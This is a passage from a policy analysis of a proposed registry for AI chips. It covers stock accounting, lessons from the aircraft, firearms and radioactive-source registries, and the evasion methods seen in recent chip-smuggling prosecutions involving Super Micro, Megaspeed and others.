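BIS also chooses its checks by suspicion rather than at random, which is a sensible way to catch offenders. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers found signs of a violation in 38 and could not complete another 94. Together these make up about 20 per cent of the checks, but the rate among ordinary cases cannot be estimated from suspicious ones, so the sampling formula does not apply. A registry would need some random checks to measure its accuracy and some targeted ones to find smugglers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many checks it needs. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary target would push staff to meet the number instead of doing thorough reviews.

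Inspecting a random sample of chips would add modestly to this work. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, the 5,000 checks in the CNAS proposal would take five inspectors, plus travel. The larger problem is that BIS has no list of chips to sample from.

### The stock account

Sampling tests entries one at a time. A stock account tests the total. It starts with the last agreed count, adds the chips that came in, subtracts those that left, and compares the answer with a new count. For a country over one year:

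| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Count at the start | 100,000 |
| Made | + 20,000 |
| Imported | + 5,000 |
| Exported | − 8,000 |
| Destroyed | − 2,000 |
| Expected at the end | 115,000 |
| Counted | 114,600 |
| Unexplained | 400 |

The 400 chips could be in a lorry, in a repair shop or in another country. Many such gaps come from timing. If a supplier records a sale on 30 December and the buyer counts the delivery on 3 January, neither includes the chips in its count at the end of the year. Everyone therefore has to count on the same day and list shipments in transit separately.

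The total can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose inspectors compare serial numbers and find that 500 listed chips are missing, while 100 chips in the racks are not on the list. The difference is still 400, but the inspectors now have 600 chips to investigate. A false report of destruction does not show up at all, so the proof of destruction has to be strong.

At three minutes a chip, inspectors would need 5,750 hours to count 115,000 chips. Owners could instead do the count, mostly by software, and inspectors could then check a random sample of their lists. A scheduled date helps here because operators need time to prepare a complete inventory, but the inspectors' visits should still be unannounced.

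Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of account for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". In plants that handle them as liquid or powder, some difference is unavoidable because scales and chemical tests are never exact. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its account could be wrong by 80 kg without any theft. The IAEA considers that about 8 kg might be enough to make a bomb.

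Chips are more like the sealed fuel assemblies in a power reactor, which inspectors can count and identify one by one. If a registry lists 115,000 chips and inspectors find 114,600, the difference is not measurement error. Someone has lost, moved or miscounted 400 chips, and a registry with serial numbers can identify them. Chip accounts could therefore be much more exact than nuclear ones, but only for chips that someone has registered.

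### Chips that were never entered

If a country registers 115,000 chips correctly and keeps another 10,000 in an undeclared building, every sample will pass and the stock account will balance. Inspectors draw their samples from the register, so larger samples and more frequent visits will not find the undeclared chips.

To find out how many chips might be missing, officials need totals from sources that did not contribute to the registry, and four kinds of source could provide them.

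| Total | How it sets a limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Working dies made, minus dies registered, leaves the number to explain | A foundry can understate its yield |
| Sales | Revenue divided by price gives the number sold | Prices are often secret, and companies that make their own chips have no sales |
| Memory supply | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory divided by the number per chip gives the most chips that anyone could have built | Different chips use different numbers of stacks |
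| Electricity use | About one megawatt supports 1,000 H100s | Other equipment uses power too, and stored chips use none |

Memory supply gives the most useful upper limit on the number of chips made, because the figures come from outside the foundry. If memory makers had supplied 600,000 stacks for H100s, which use five each, nobody could have built more than 120,000 H100s. A registry listing 115,000 could then be missing at most 5,000, and fewer if the packaging firm could prove that it had spoiled some stacks. The limit is less precise when the buyer makes several models, because they can use different numbers of stacks. A B200 uses eight, so the same 600,000 stacks would make only 75,000 B200s.

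Sales figures are less precise. Revenue of $30 billion would mean 1 million chips at $30,000 each but about 909,000 at $33,000, so a 10 per cent error in the price changes the count by about 91,000. Electricity use is better for finding sites than for counting chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 10 megawatts, which a power company would notice, but officials could not tell from the meter whether the building held 9,000 chips or 11,000.

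Public estimates are far too imprecise to check a registry against. If Epoch AI's figure of 15 million H100 equivalents were wrong by 5 per cent, the error would be 750,000, or 75 times the number of chips in the smaller of Barnett's training runs. The top of Epoch AI's range for chips diverted to China by the end of 2025 is more than five times the bottom. Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 alone is proportionally wider. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

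Governments could estimate the number of AI chips much more accurately than outside researchers, because they can demand production records from foundries and delivery records from memory companies. For new chips, those records could reduce the uncertainty to a few per cent or less. They would help less with chips from earlier years, since production records do not show how many chips still work or which country they are in.

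## How accurate registries of other goods have been

There is no AI chip registry to measure, so the closest evidence about errors comes from registries of other durable goods that have serial numbers and change hands. American auditors have examined four such registries, which cover civil aircraft, machine guns and similar weapons, sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, and dangerous radioactive sources. Many of the findings come from Offices of Inspector General (OIGs), the auditors inside federal departments and agencies.

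A register can list something that no longer exists, omit something that does, or name the wrong owner. Published error rates usually combine outdated entries with wrong owners and leave out omissions, because auditors normally start from the list of entries.

### Aircraft, before and after renewal

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives each American civil aircraft a number, which the owner paints on the outside, and records the owner's name and address. Somebody has to tell the FAA when an owner sells or scraps an aircraft, moves house or dies, but often nobody did. The FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010) estimated that 36.5 per cent of the records for about 357,000 registered aircraft were inaccurate.

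From 1980 the FAA had required a report from any owner whose entry had seen no activity for three years. But it had no effective way to deal with unreturned forms, so it eventually told owners with no changes that they need not reply. After that, a missing report could mean either that nothing had changed or that the aircraft had been scrapped years earlier. The FAA could revoke the registration of an owner who didn't reply, but the post office returned many of those orders as undeliverable too. The FAA then kept the aircraft on the register to avoid giving its number to another aircraft. About 17,000 other entries had been marked "sale reported" for more than six months, which meant that the FAA knew of a sale but no buyer had applied to register.

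In October 2010 the FAA made aircraft registrations expire. Every owner had to re-register within three years and then renew every three years, an interval the FAA chose after comparing several. It sends two reminders, and if the owner doesn't renew, it cancels the registration number and keeps it out of use for five years in case the old aircraft is still flying.

| System | Share of records wrong | Cost over 20 years |
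|---|---|---|
| Existing reports, no expiry | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every 7 years | 21.7% (forecast) | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every 5 years | 12.5% (forecast) | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every 3 years | 5.7% (forecast) | $29.9 million |

Even the most expensive option costs less than $5 per aircraft per year. However, the FAA does not appear to have published a measured error rate since 2010, so nobody outside the agency knows whether the forecast came true. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reported that the register had shrunk to just under 300,000 aircraft by 2020. The drop is consistent with the removal of many dead entries, but exports and ordinary scrapping would also have reduced the total.

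Renewal did much less to correct errors about ownership. DOT OIG (2013), the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the FAA did not check re-registrations against the original records. It also estimated that about 5,600, or 54 per cent, of the aircraft held in trusts for foreign owners had incomplete registrations. According to the Washington Examiner's *FAA pilot, aircraft register full of holes*, that estimate came from a random sample of 68 out of 10,292, in which 37 entries were incomplete, so the true number could be anywhere from about 4,400 to 6,800. In some cases even the trustees could not say who was behind the trust, according to DOT OIG's *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees*. Skift reports that the 2013 audit also found 130 cases of aircraft registered more than once, to different entities.

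The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found much the same problem. GAO's *FAA Aircraft Registry* (2020) includes cases of aircraft registered to organisations under American narcotics sanctions. GAO (2024) reports that the FAA had yet to carry out 12 of 15 recommendations on fraud and still generally relied on owners to certify their own eligibility. Owners who lie on the first form can therefore repeat the lie at every renewal.

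The FAA has since given up part of the improvement it forecast by lengthening the renewal interval from three years to seven (*Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration*, 2022). Congress had asked for this only for noncommercial aircraft, but the FAA applied it to all aircraft because, according to an agency notice, it could not tell commercial and noncommercial ones apart. A lawyer quoted by NBAA (2023), the business-aviation association, called the change an excellent solution to the registry's backlog. If the 2010 forecast was right, the change will also let the share of wrong records rise to nearly four times what it would have been with three-year renewal.

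### Machine guns and the registry's own mistakes

The federal registry of machine guns, silencers and similar weapons has much stricter rules. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) must approve each transfer before it happens, and possessing an unregistered weapon can bring ten years in prison. OHGOOD, by comparison, would let companies report a chip's sale about a week afterwards.

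Strict rules did not produce an accurate firearms register. The Justice Department inspector general's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007) surveyed 299 ATF inspectors who compare the register with dealers' stock. 46.5 per cent said that the two disagreed always or most of the time, and 44.4 per cent said that the register was at fault always or most of the time. Only 2 per cent said that the dealer usually was. These opinions can't be converted into an error rate, because one wrong entry makes a dealer's list disagree whether the dealer has ten weapons or a thousand. One dealer thought 25 to 30 per cent of his own list was wrong. The Justice Department's *Discovery Issues* mentions an alleged 50 per cent error rate in the 1990s, but that figure came from remarks at a training session.

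Many of the errors arose inside ATF. If a new form gave a different barrel length, the software could split one weapon's record into two. Changing one weapon's record could alter the records of every other weapon on the same form. Staff had no standard abbreviation for "9-millimetre", so a search for one version could miss the others. ATF had not modified the database since 1997, and it had suspended work on an online filing system for lack of money. When inspectors reported errors, ATF sometimes had not fixed them by the next inspection.

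The same register worked well for single cases. ATF's criminal investigators sent in full details of a weapon and a suspect, and they believed they had never received a wrong answer, because staff ran many searches and read the results one by one. DOJ OIG found no wrongful prosecution caused by an error. A chip registry with untidy records might likewise help trace one smuggled chip but be useless for calculating a national total or drawing a random sample.

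The registry also had the other two kinds of error. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (1999) concluded that it probably listed dead people as owners. Nearly half of its 1.9 million entries in 2006 were for flash-bang grenades. Most of these work only once, so after the police use one, its entry stays in the registry unless somebody reports the use. Treasury OIG also found that contract staff had probably destroyed some registration documents in 1988, which could leave lawful owners with no entry, but it could not establish how many documents were destroyed. If an owner can produce their copy of the approved form, ATF assumes that its own record is wrong and corrects it. A chip registry could give owners the same protection by issuing signed receipts.

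### Weapons in Ukraine

For some sensitive weapons that it supplies to other countries, the US Defense Department requires inspections of the storage sites and a check of every serial number, first within 90 days of arrival and then once a year. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that in June 2023 these checks were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of these weapons in Ukraine, or 59 per cent. It also found that the department's database of the weapons was inaccurate.

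The audit measured how much of the checking had happened on time. Task & Purpose points out that it did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so those overdue for a check were not necessarily missing. The reasons for the delay were practical. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) describes a single inspector covering several logistics hubs at one location, and a Defense Department policy that kept inspectors away from the front line, where many of the weapons soon went.

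Compliance improved within a year. *12% of US Aid to Ukraine 'Delinquent or Unaccounted For'* (2024), a Russian news report reposted by GlobalSecurity.org, quotes the inspector general as saying that 88 per cent of the articles were compliant in the spring of 2024. This figure is a share of articles, while the 59 per cent was a share of value, so comparing them does not show how much compliance improved. DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (December 2024) confirmed "significant improvements". Ukrainian forces did some of the counting themselves, which helps where American inspectors cannot go but relies on the holder to report accurately.

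### Radioactive sources

The system most like the chip proposals tracks sealed radioactive sources, which hospitals and industry use for purposes such as treating cancer and checking welds. *National Source Tracking of Sealed Sources* (2006), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, requires licensed holders to report when they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of a source, so both sender and receiver report each transfer. Federal regulations give holders until the end of the next business day to report. The NRC explains that each holder must also compare the record with its stock once a year.

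No published audit appears to give this system's error rate. The inspector general's audits dealt with other problems. In 2006, NRC OIG's *Audit of the Development of the National Source Tracking System* warned that the agency had based its plans on unreliable data. In 2010, NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* recommended looking for other ways for licensees to log in. The only hint about accuracy is a notice in NRC's *National Source Tracking System* (2016) asking licensees to file any missing transactions before the annual check, so evidently some reports do not arrive by the next day.

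The system also covers only the two most dangerous categories of source. GAO urged the NRC to add the third, because some smaller quantities can still be dangerous.

### The error that audits miss

The table separates the three kinds of error.

| Registry | Entry for something gone | Thing with no entry | Wrong or unclear owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Part of the 36.5% before 2010 | Not measured | Part of the 36.5%; 54% of foreign-owner trusts incomplete in 2013 |
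| Machine guns | Probable, number unknown | Some documents lost, number unknown | Known to occur, number unknown |
| Weapons in Ukraine | Not measured | Not measured | Not examined |
| Radioactive sources | No published rate | No published rate | No published rate |

Nobody has measured how many items are missing from any of the four registries. ATF seized 3,030 weapons of types that require registration in 2006, and many were unregistered, but seizures depend on where the police look. The Defense Department is better placed to find missing entries because it can compare its Ukraine database with its own shipping records. A chip registry could similarly be compared with the production records of foundries and memory makers.

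The machine-gun law also made some gaps in the registry permanent. Owners had a 30-day amnesty in 1968 to register their guns. Anyone who finds an unregistered one now, such as an heir clearing a house, cannot register it and has to give it up. A chip registry with a similar deadline would give owners who missed it by honest mistake a reason not to come forward.

### How AI chips differ

Chips have two large advantages over aircraft. Recent models can prove their identity over a network, so a registry can contact the chip itself when a letter to its owner is returned undelivered. Most chips are also in large data centres owned by a few companies, whereas the FAA has to reach hundreds of thousands of aircraft owners. A cloud company could renew 100,000 entries overnight at almost no cost.

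Other differences make chips harder to track. An aircraft may fly for 40 years, but an owner may replace a chip after three years, before its registration would first be renewed under the FAA's old schedule. A distributor may own chips for only two days. Aircraft need runways and display their registration numbers, and radiation detectors can find many radioactive sources. But a used H100 worth $18,500 fits in a suitcase and emits nothing that would identify it.

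A rough calculation shows how much a short life matters. Suppose that a third of chips are resold or retired each year, and that owners fail to report one such change in ten:

33% × 10% ≈ 3.3% of entries going wrong each year

With renewal every three years, the average entry is a year and a half old:

3.3% × 1.5 ≈ 5% of entries wrong at any time

With monthly renewal, the average entry is half a month old, and the share of wrong entries falls to about 0.14 per cent. In a register of 15 million chips, that reduces the number of wrong entries from 750,000 to about 21,000. The calculation assumes that renewal catches every unreported change, which the FAA's experience with false owners contradicts. Checking a chip's signature would not catch every change either, because the signature does not identify the owner.

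### Which lessons the evidence supports

Periodic renewal has the best support, although the evidence consists of a forecast and a shrinking register. Registrations of chips connected to a network should be renewed at least monthly. Chips kept offline would need a yearly declaration backed by inspections.

When nobody renews an entry in a chip registry, officials should mark it "unconfirmed" and keep counting the chip as usable, rather than cancel the entry as the FAA does for aircraft. Cancellation works for aircraft because flying without registration is illegal and the number on the side makes a violation easy to notice. An unregistered chip computes just as well as a registered one, and deleting its entry would only hide it from inspectors.

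The evidence for requiring both buyer and seller to report is limited. The FAA's 17,000 unfinished sales show what can happen when the seller reports a sale and the buyer doesn't, but the tracking system for radioactive sources, which receives reports from both, has no published error rate to compare. There is even less evidence for short deadlines. None of the four registries has compared a one-day deadline with a thirty-day one, and Ukraine's 90-day limit achieved little while there were too few inspectors to meet it.

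The evidence for checking owners' identities is similarly limited. The aircraft audits show the harm from not checking, but no audit has measured how much checking would help. The evidence for spending money on the database itself is better, since ATF's software and working methods created errors that no dealer could have prevented. BIS fell behind on a few hundred checks in China and Hong Kong, so it might well make similar mistakes with millions of chips. Publishing the results of its random checks would show how many it makes.

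## Evasions a registry cannot catch

Most of the wrong entries that auditors found in other registries came from carelessness, which reminders and better software can reduce. Smugglers deliberately choose false entries that the checks will accept, and some evasions need no false entry.

| Evasion | What the record shows | Why the checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Production outside the scheme | Nothing | Inspectors draw their samples from the register, and these chips are not in it |
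| False identity | A chip under another chip's number or another product's name | A copied label looks the same as a real one |
| Front company | The right chip and a real company that is buying for somebody else | The company exists and confirms its deliveries |
| Move between inspections | The right owner and an old location | Nobody looks between one check and the next |
| False retirement | A destroyed chip | Officials have stopped looking for it |
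| Rented computing power | Every entry correct | The barred user never owns, holds or moves the chip |
| Seizure by a government | A new holder, or thousands of chips that stop replying at once | The checks work, but the registry has no power over the state |

### Chips made outside the scheme

Memory makers' records limit how many chips a foundry can hide, but only if the memory comes from companies that report to the registry. A state outside the registry could make the dies, the memory and the finished chips domestically, as China is trying to do.

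Estimates of Huawei's output show how uncertain an outside count would be. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. Neither figure comes from published factory records. Some of these chips probably contain the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

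A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's TPP, so 600,000 of them would equal about 480,000 H100s. That is about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock in January 2026, and 48 times the number of chips in the smaller of Barnett's training runs. Officials could narrow the uncertainty by tracking sales of chipmaking equipment and opening up Huawei's products to see who made the parts, but their estimates would still span a range of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. American export controls can work despite that uncertainty, because they don't forbid Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, but a treaty that limits training could not.

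### Front companies and false identities

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a property deal. Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Fortune (2025) reports that one of the accused, Brian Raymond, ran a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Prosecutors had not proved any of this when they announced the charges.

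A national registry might have raised an alert when Janford opened its account, because a company with "Realtor" in its name has little obvious use for 400 data-centre GPUs. It might have raised another when Janford declared where the chips were, because in use they would draw more than 100 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary office can supply. The later steps would have raised no alerts, because Janford and the distributor could both have confirmed the sale, A100s cannot sign messages, and a smuggler does not report an export. The sale would not have been recorded under the Chip Security Act, because both companies were in the United States.

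A Texas smuggling case shows that an honest answer about ownership may reveal very little. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global had been inactive since 2014 when it began buying H100s and H200s in October 2024, operating from a vacant office. It bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. A registry that asked for the beneficial owner would have correctly recorded Hsu, an American citizen.

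Hao Global's funding was more suspicious. The US attorney said that more than $50 million had come from companies and people with links to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). A registry could require large new buyers to show how they are paying, as banks already do. That would expose a company funded like Hao Global, but a front company with a real business and a domestic bank loan could still pass.

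In Singapore, prosecutors have brought 41 charges over 917 servers that two companies bought from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the buyers allegedly had reason to think the servers were linked to crime. If so, the buyers and Aperia could still have confirmed every serial number to a registry. It would have been more useful for officials to add the purchases together and ask where the buyers would run the chips, since 917 servers with eight GPUs each hold 7,336.

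False chip identities are easier to deal with, because new labels, such as the Sandkyan ones, do not change a recent chip's device key. The key does not help with older chips, and a holder can always claim that a newer chip is broken.

### The Super Micro case

The most detailed public account of deceived inspectors comes from an indictment unsealed in New York in March 2026. It charges three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's summary, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a South-East Asian company called "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late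 April and mid-May 2025.

Assuming $350,000 for a server of eight GPUs:

$510 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 1,460 servers, or about 11,700 chips

On that assumption, enough chips for the smaller of Barnett's training runs crossed the border in about three weeks.

The indictment alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. The company audited one warehouse in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Sun and another broker put serial-number stickers on replicas before a Commerce Department inspection in December. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun is also accused of lying to the Commerce officer.

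Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it.

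The table shows what a registry might have done at each step, if the allegations are true.

| Step | What the registry would have received | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 orders servers | A request from a real company | Only if officials check that it has the space and power to run them |
| Company-1 confirms delivery | Matching lists from buyer and seller | No |
| The servers leave for China | Nothing | No |
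| The declared warehouse stays full for months | Thousands of servers marked "stored" | Yes |
| Officials send the chips random numbers | No replies | Only if owners must connect stored chips on request |
| An inspector reads the labels on replicas | The expected serial numbers | No |
| An inspector asks the servers to sign and calculate | No valid signature or result | Yes |

The warehouse would have been the earliest strong clue, because AI servers lose value quickly and few honest buyers leave thousands of them in boxes. Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew and put shipments on hold. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds removed, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Registry alerts should therefore also go to an official outside the selling company.

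Asking a random sample of servers to sign would defeat this trick, but an owner could still bring the real chips back for each visit or show the same chips at two sites. Counting every site on the same day prevents the double showing, and frequent location checks between visits leave less time to move chips. If a site keeps its machines offline, officials would still know where the chips were only on the days they visited.

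### Megaspeed and the rack in Shanghai

The accusations against Megaspeed are less settled. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, founded the company in 2023. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. A registry that limited new companies' first orders would at least have slowed Megaspeed's growth until someone had checked the first deliveries.

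The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list the same month. On 23 November 2026 the United States moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing does not state that any diversion occurred. American authorities have disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Singapore questioned Alice Huang and released her because, its prime minister said, it had no basis to prosecute, but its investigation of the company continues (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*).

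Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026, after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips, and found empty racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. Some of it apparently arrived after Nvidia's own ban, perhaps from server builders that did not know of the ban or had older orders to fill. A registry that screened buyers for every seller would have warned those builders, shown the police which chips to look for, and required the subsidiary to report where the chips had gone. The empty racks alone do not show whether the chips were smuggled or moved lawfully.

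The clearest physical evidence comes from Shanghai. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre there, linked to Alice Huang, had installed a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips. Three days later the rack's Taiwanese builder, Gigabyte, said it had traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had all the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached China.

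Gigabyte's sales records identified the first buyer quickly, and a registry would have done little better at that step. The first alert could have come only after the sale, when the chips stopped responding to location checks or responded from too far away. A shared record would have helped Malaysia more, because its trade minister had to ask Nvidia publicly for the names of the company's Malaysian customers.

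The serial numbers became known because Chinese financing documents listed them. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment to raise money, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Lenders want to know exactly what equipment they can seize, even if the buyer was not supposed to have it. A foreign registry could not count on seeing such documents, but investigators should look for them.

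Megaspeed has promised that a law firm will inventory its GPUs. An inventory of current chips can reveal missing ones only if someone compares it with suppliers' deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia had spent months investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any hardware, without finding out.

### Rented computing power

A company can use restricted chips without smuggling any. A customer in Shanghai can sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its data and train a model there. Every registry entry stays correct, and the chips pass every inspection, location check and inventory check.

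When the training ends, the customer downloads the finished model. One with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 billion bits a second:

2 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds

The model would reach Shanghai in 27 minutes. Keeping the chips outside China does not keep the model outside China.

Renting chips is an evasion only where a rule bars the user, and few rules did before BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026. Tencent's reported rental of chips in the Osaka area, for example, became public as a commercial contract.

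Megaspeed's business seems to have been mostly of this kind. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of internal records listing about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. The total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure how much hardware Megaspeed had. Some of the largest deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. One was a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement to supply computing power, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

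$1.52 billion ÷ 440 ≈ $3.5 million per system

That is about the price of a rack of 72 GPUs. If the systems were such racks, the order covered 31,680 chips, more than three times the number needed for the smaller of Barnett's training runs. The records do not show who used the computing power, whether anyone in China used it remotely, or whether hardware went to China. Alibaba disputes Apex's place on the Entity List and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

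A field for the user would help, but even a correct entry might not show who ultimately uses the chips. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries had about $300 million of cloud agreements with each other. For chips covered by such an agreement, the registry could list one Megaspeed company as the owner and another as the user. If the second company then rented the chips to Apex, officials would have to learn of that contract and look up Apex's parent before they reached Alibaba. Alibaba also sells cloud services, so the final user could be one of its customers, in any country.

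Following that chain means inspecting contracts and accounts instead of chips. Cloud companies would have to identify each large customer, its ultimate parent, and anyone to whom it resells capacity. A chip registry could help officials to test the answers, because it gives them the total capacity of each site. The 1,024 GPUs in the earlier example can supply:

1,024 GPUs × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 9 million GPU-hours a year

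If the cloud company's reported customers used 6 million, officials could ask about the other 3 million. Some would be idle time and repairs, which error logs and electricity bills could help confirm.

Even a complete record of chip hours would not expose a customer secretly working for someone else, and it would do little about a barred company that divided its work among many providers in several countries. A large training run is difficult to split this way because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the work of serving a finished model to the public is easy to divide.

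Renting chips to Chinese users leaves outsiders more control than smuggling does. A provider can cut off a tenant in minutes, and the host country's government can send inspectors, but nobody outside China can recover smuggled chips once they are there. A strict ban on rentals might also increase demand for smuggled chips.

That demand is set to continue. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* repeats a New York Times report that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House has added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Such rules would govern who may rent, but it would still be hard to check whether providers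 name their customers truthfully.

### False retirement and open seizure

None of these cases depended on a false report that chips had been destroyed, unsurprisingly, since no law requires owners to report destruction. A registry would give owners a reason to lie about it. Requiring them to shred chips in front of a witness or return them to the maker would stop most false reports, though an owner might still pass off a broken chip as a working one.

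A government can seize chips without deceiving anyone. Suppose a state takes over a foreign company's data centre with 100,000 chips. If it leaves the chips connected, they keep sending signed replies from the registered building, and officials need only change the holder's name in the registry. If it disconnects them, all 100,000 stop replying at once and officials know within hours.

They can then stop selling the country new chips and spare parts, but the chips it already has would last for years. If 5 per cent failed each year and nobody repaired them, about 86,000 would still work after three years. Offline licensing could stop the chips sooner if they were built to support it, but Nvidia's objections to kill switches would apply. The best protection is to consider the risk before the sale and limit how many chips go to a country that might seize them.

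### How many chips smugglers have taken

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have grown quickly.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and Grunewald, 2023 | 2023 | None | Hundreds to a few thousand chips |
| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Figure cited by CSET, 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | Over 450,000 chips | – |
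| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The rows cover different periods and use different units, so they do not show a yearly growth rate. CSET's figure and Epoch AI's could both be right if many of the smuggled chips were more powerful than an H100. Tavenner says the 450,000 chips are enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

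Feldgoise told Tavenner how researchers reach such totals. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. CNAS and Epoch AI then used statistical models to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. The result depends heavily on the share that remains hidden. Suppose that the known schemes account for 100,000 chips:

If half of all smuggling is hidden: 100,000 ÷ 50% = 200,000 chips

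If nine-tenths is hidden: 100,000 ÷ 10% = 1,000,000 chips

Feldgoise uses the same two shares to show how uncertain the true scale is. Better models cannot remove this uncertainty, because the cases investigators find may differ from the ones they miss.

Each missing chip came from a factory, and most probably had a lawful first buyer, so somebody had an invoice and usually a serial number. But nobody could combine those records and subtract the chips still in the right place, so researchers had to estimate the total from the few missing chips that investigators had found. A registry would replace part of that estimate with a list of chips whose holders had failed to confirm them. The list would include many innocent cases, but officials could work through it.

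A few large schemes may account for much of the total. Company-1's purchases of $2.5 billion would come to about 57,000 chips at $350,000 a server. If all of them went to China, which the charges do not establish, this scheme would account for about an eighth of the 450,000.

### Whether an imperfect registry is worth having

Opponents of a registry can argue from these cases that it would burden honest owners and miss determined smugglers. Gigabyte had its permits and a signed promise, and the rack still reached Shanghai. The people charged in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared thousands of replicas, so more paperwork would hardly have stopped them. Yet every university and small reseller would have to declare its chips and answer questions whenever one went offline.

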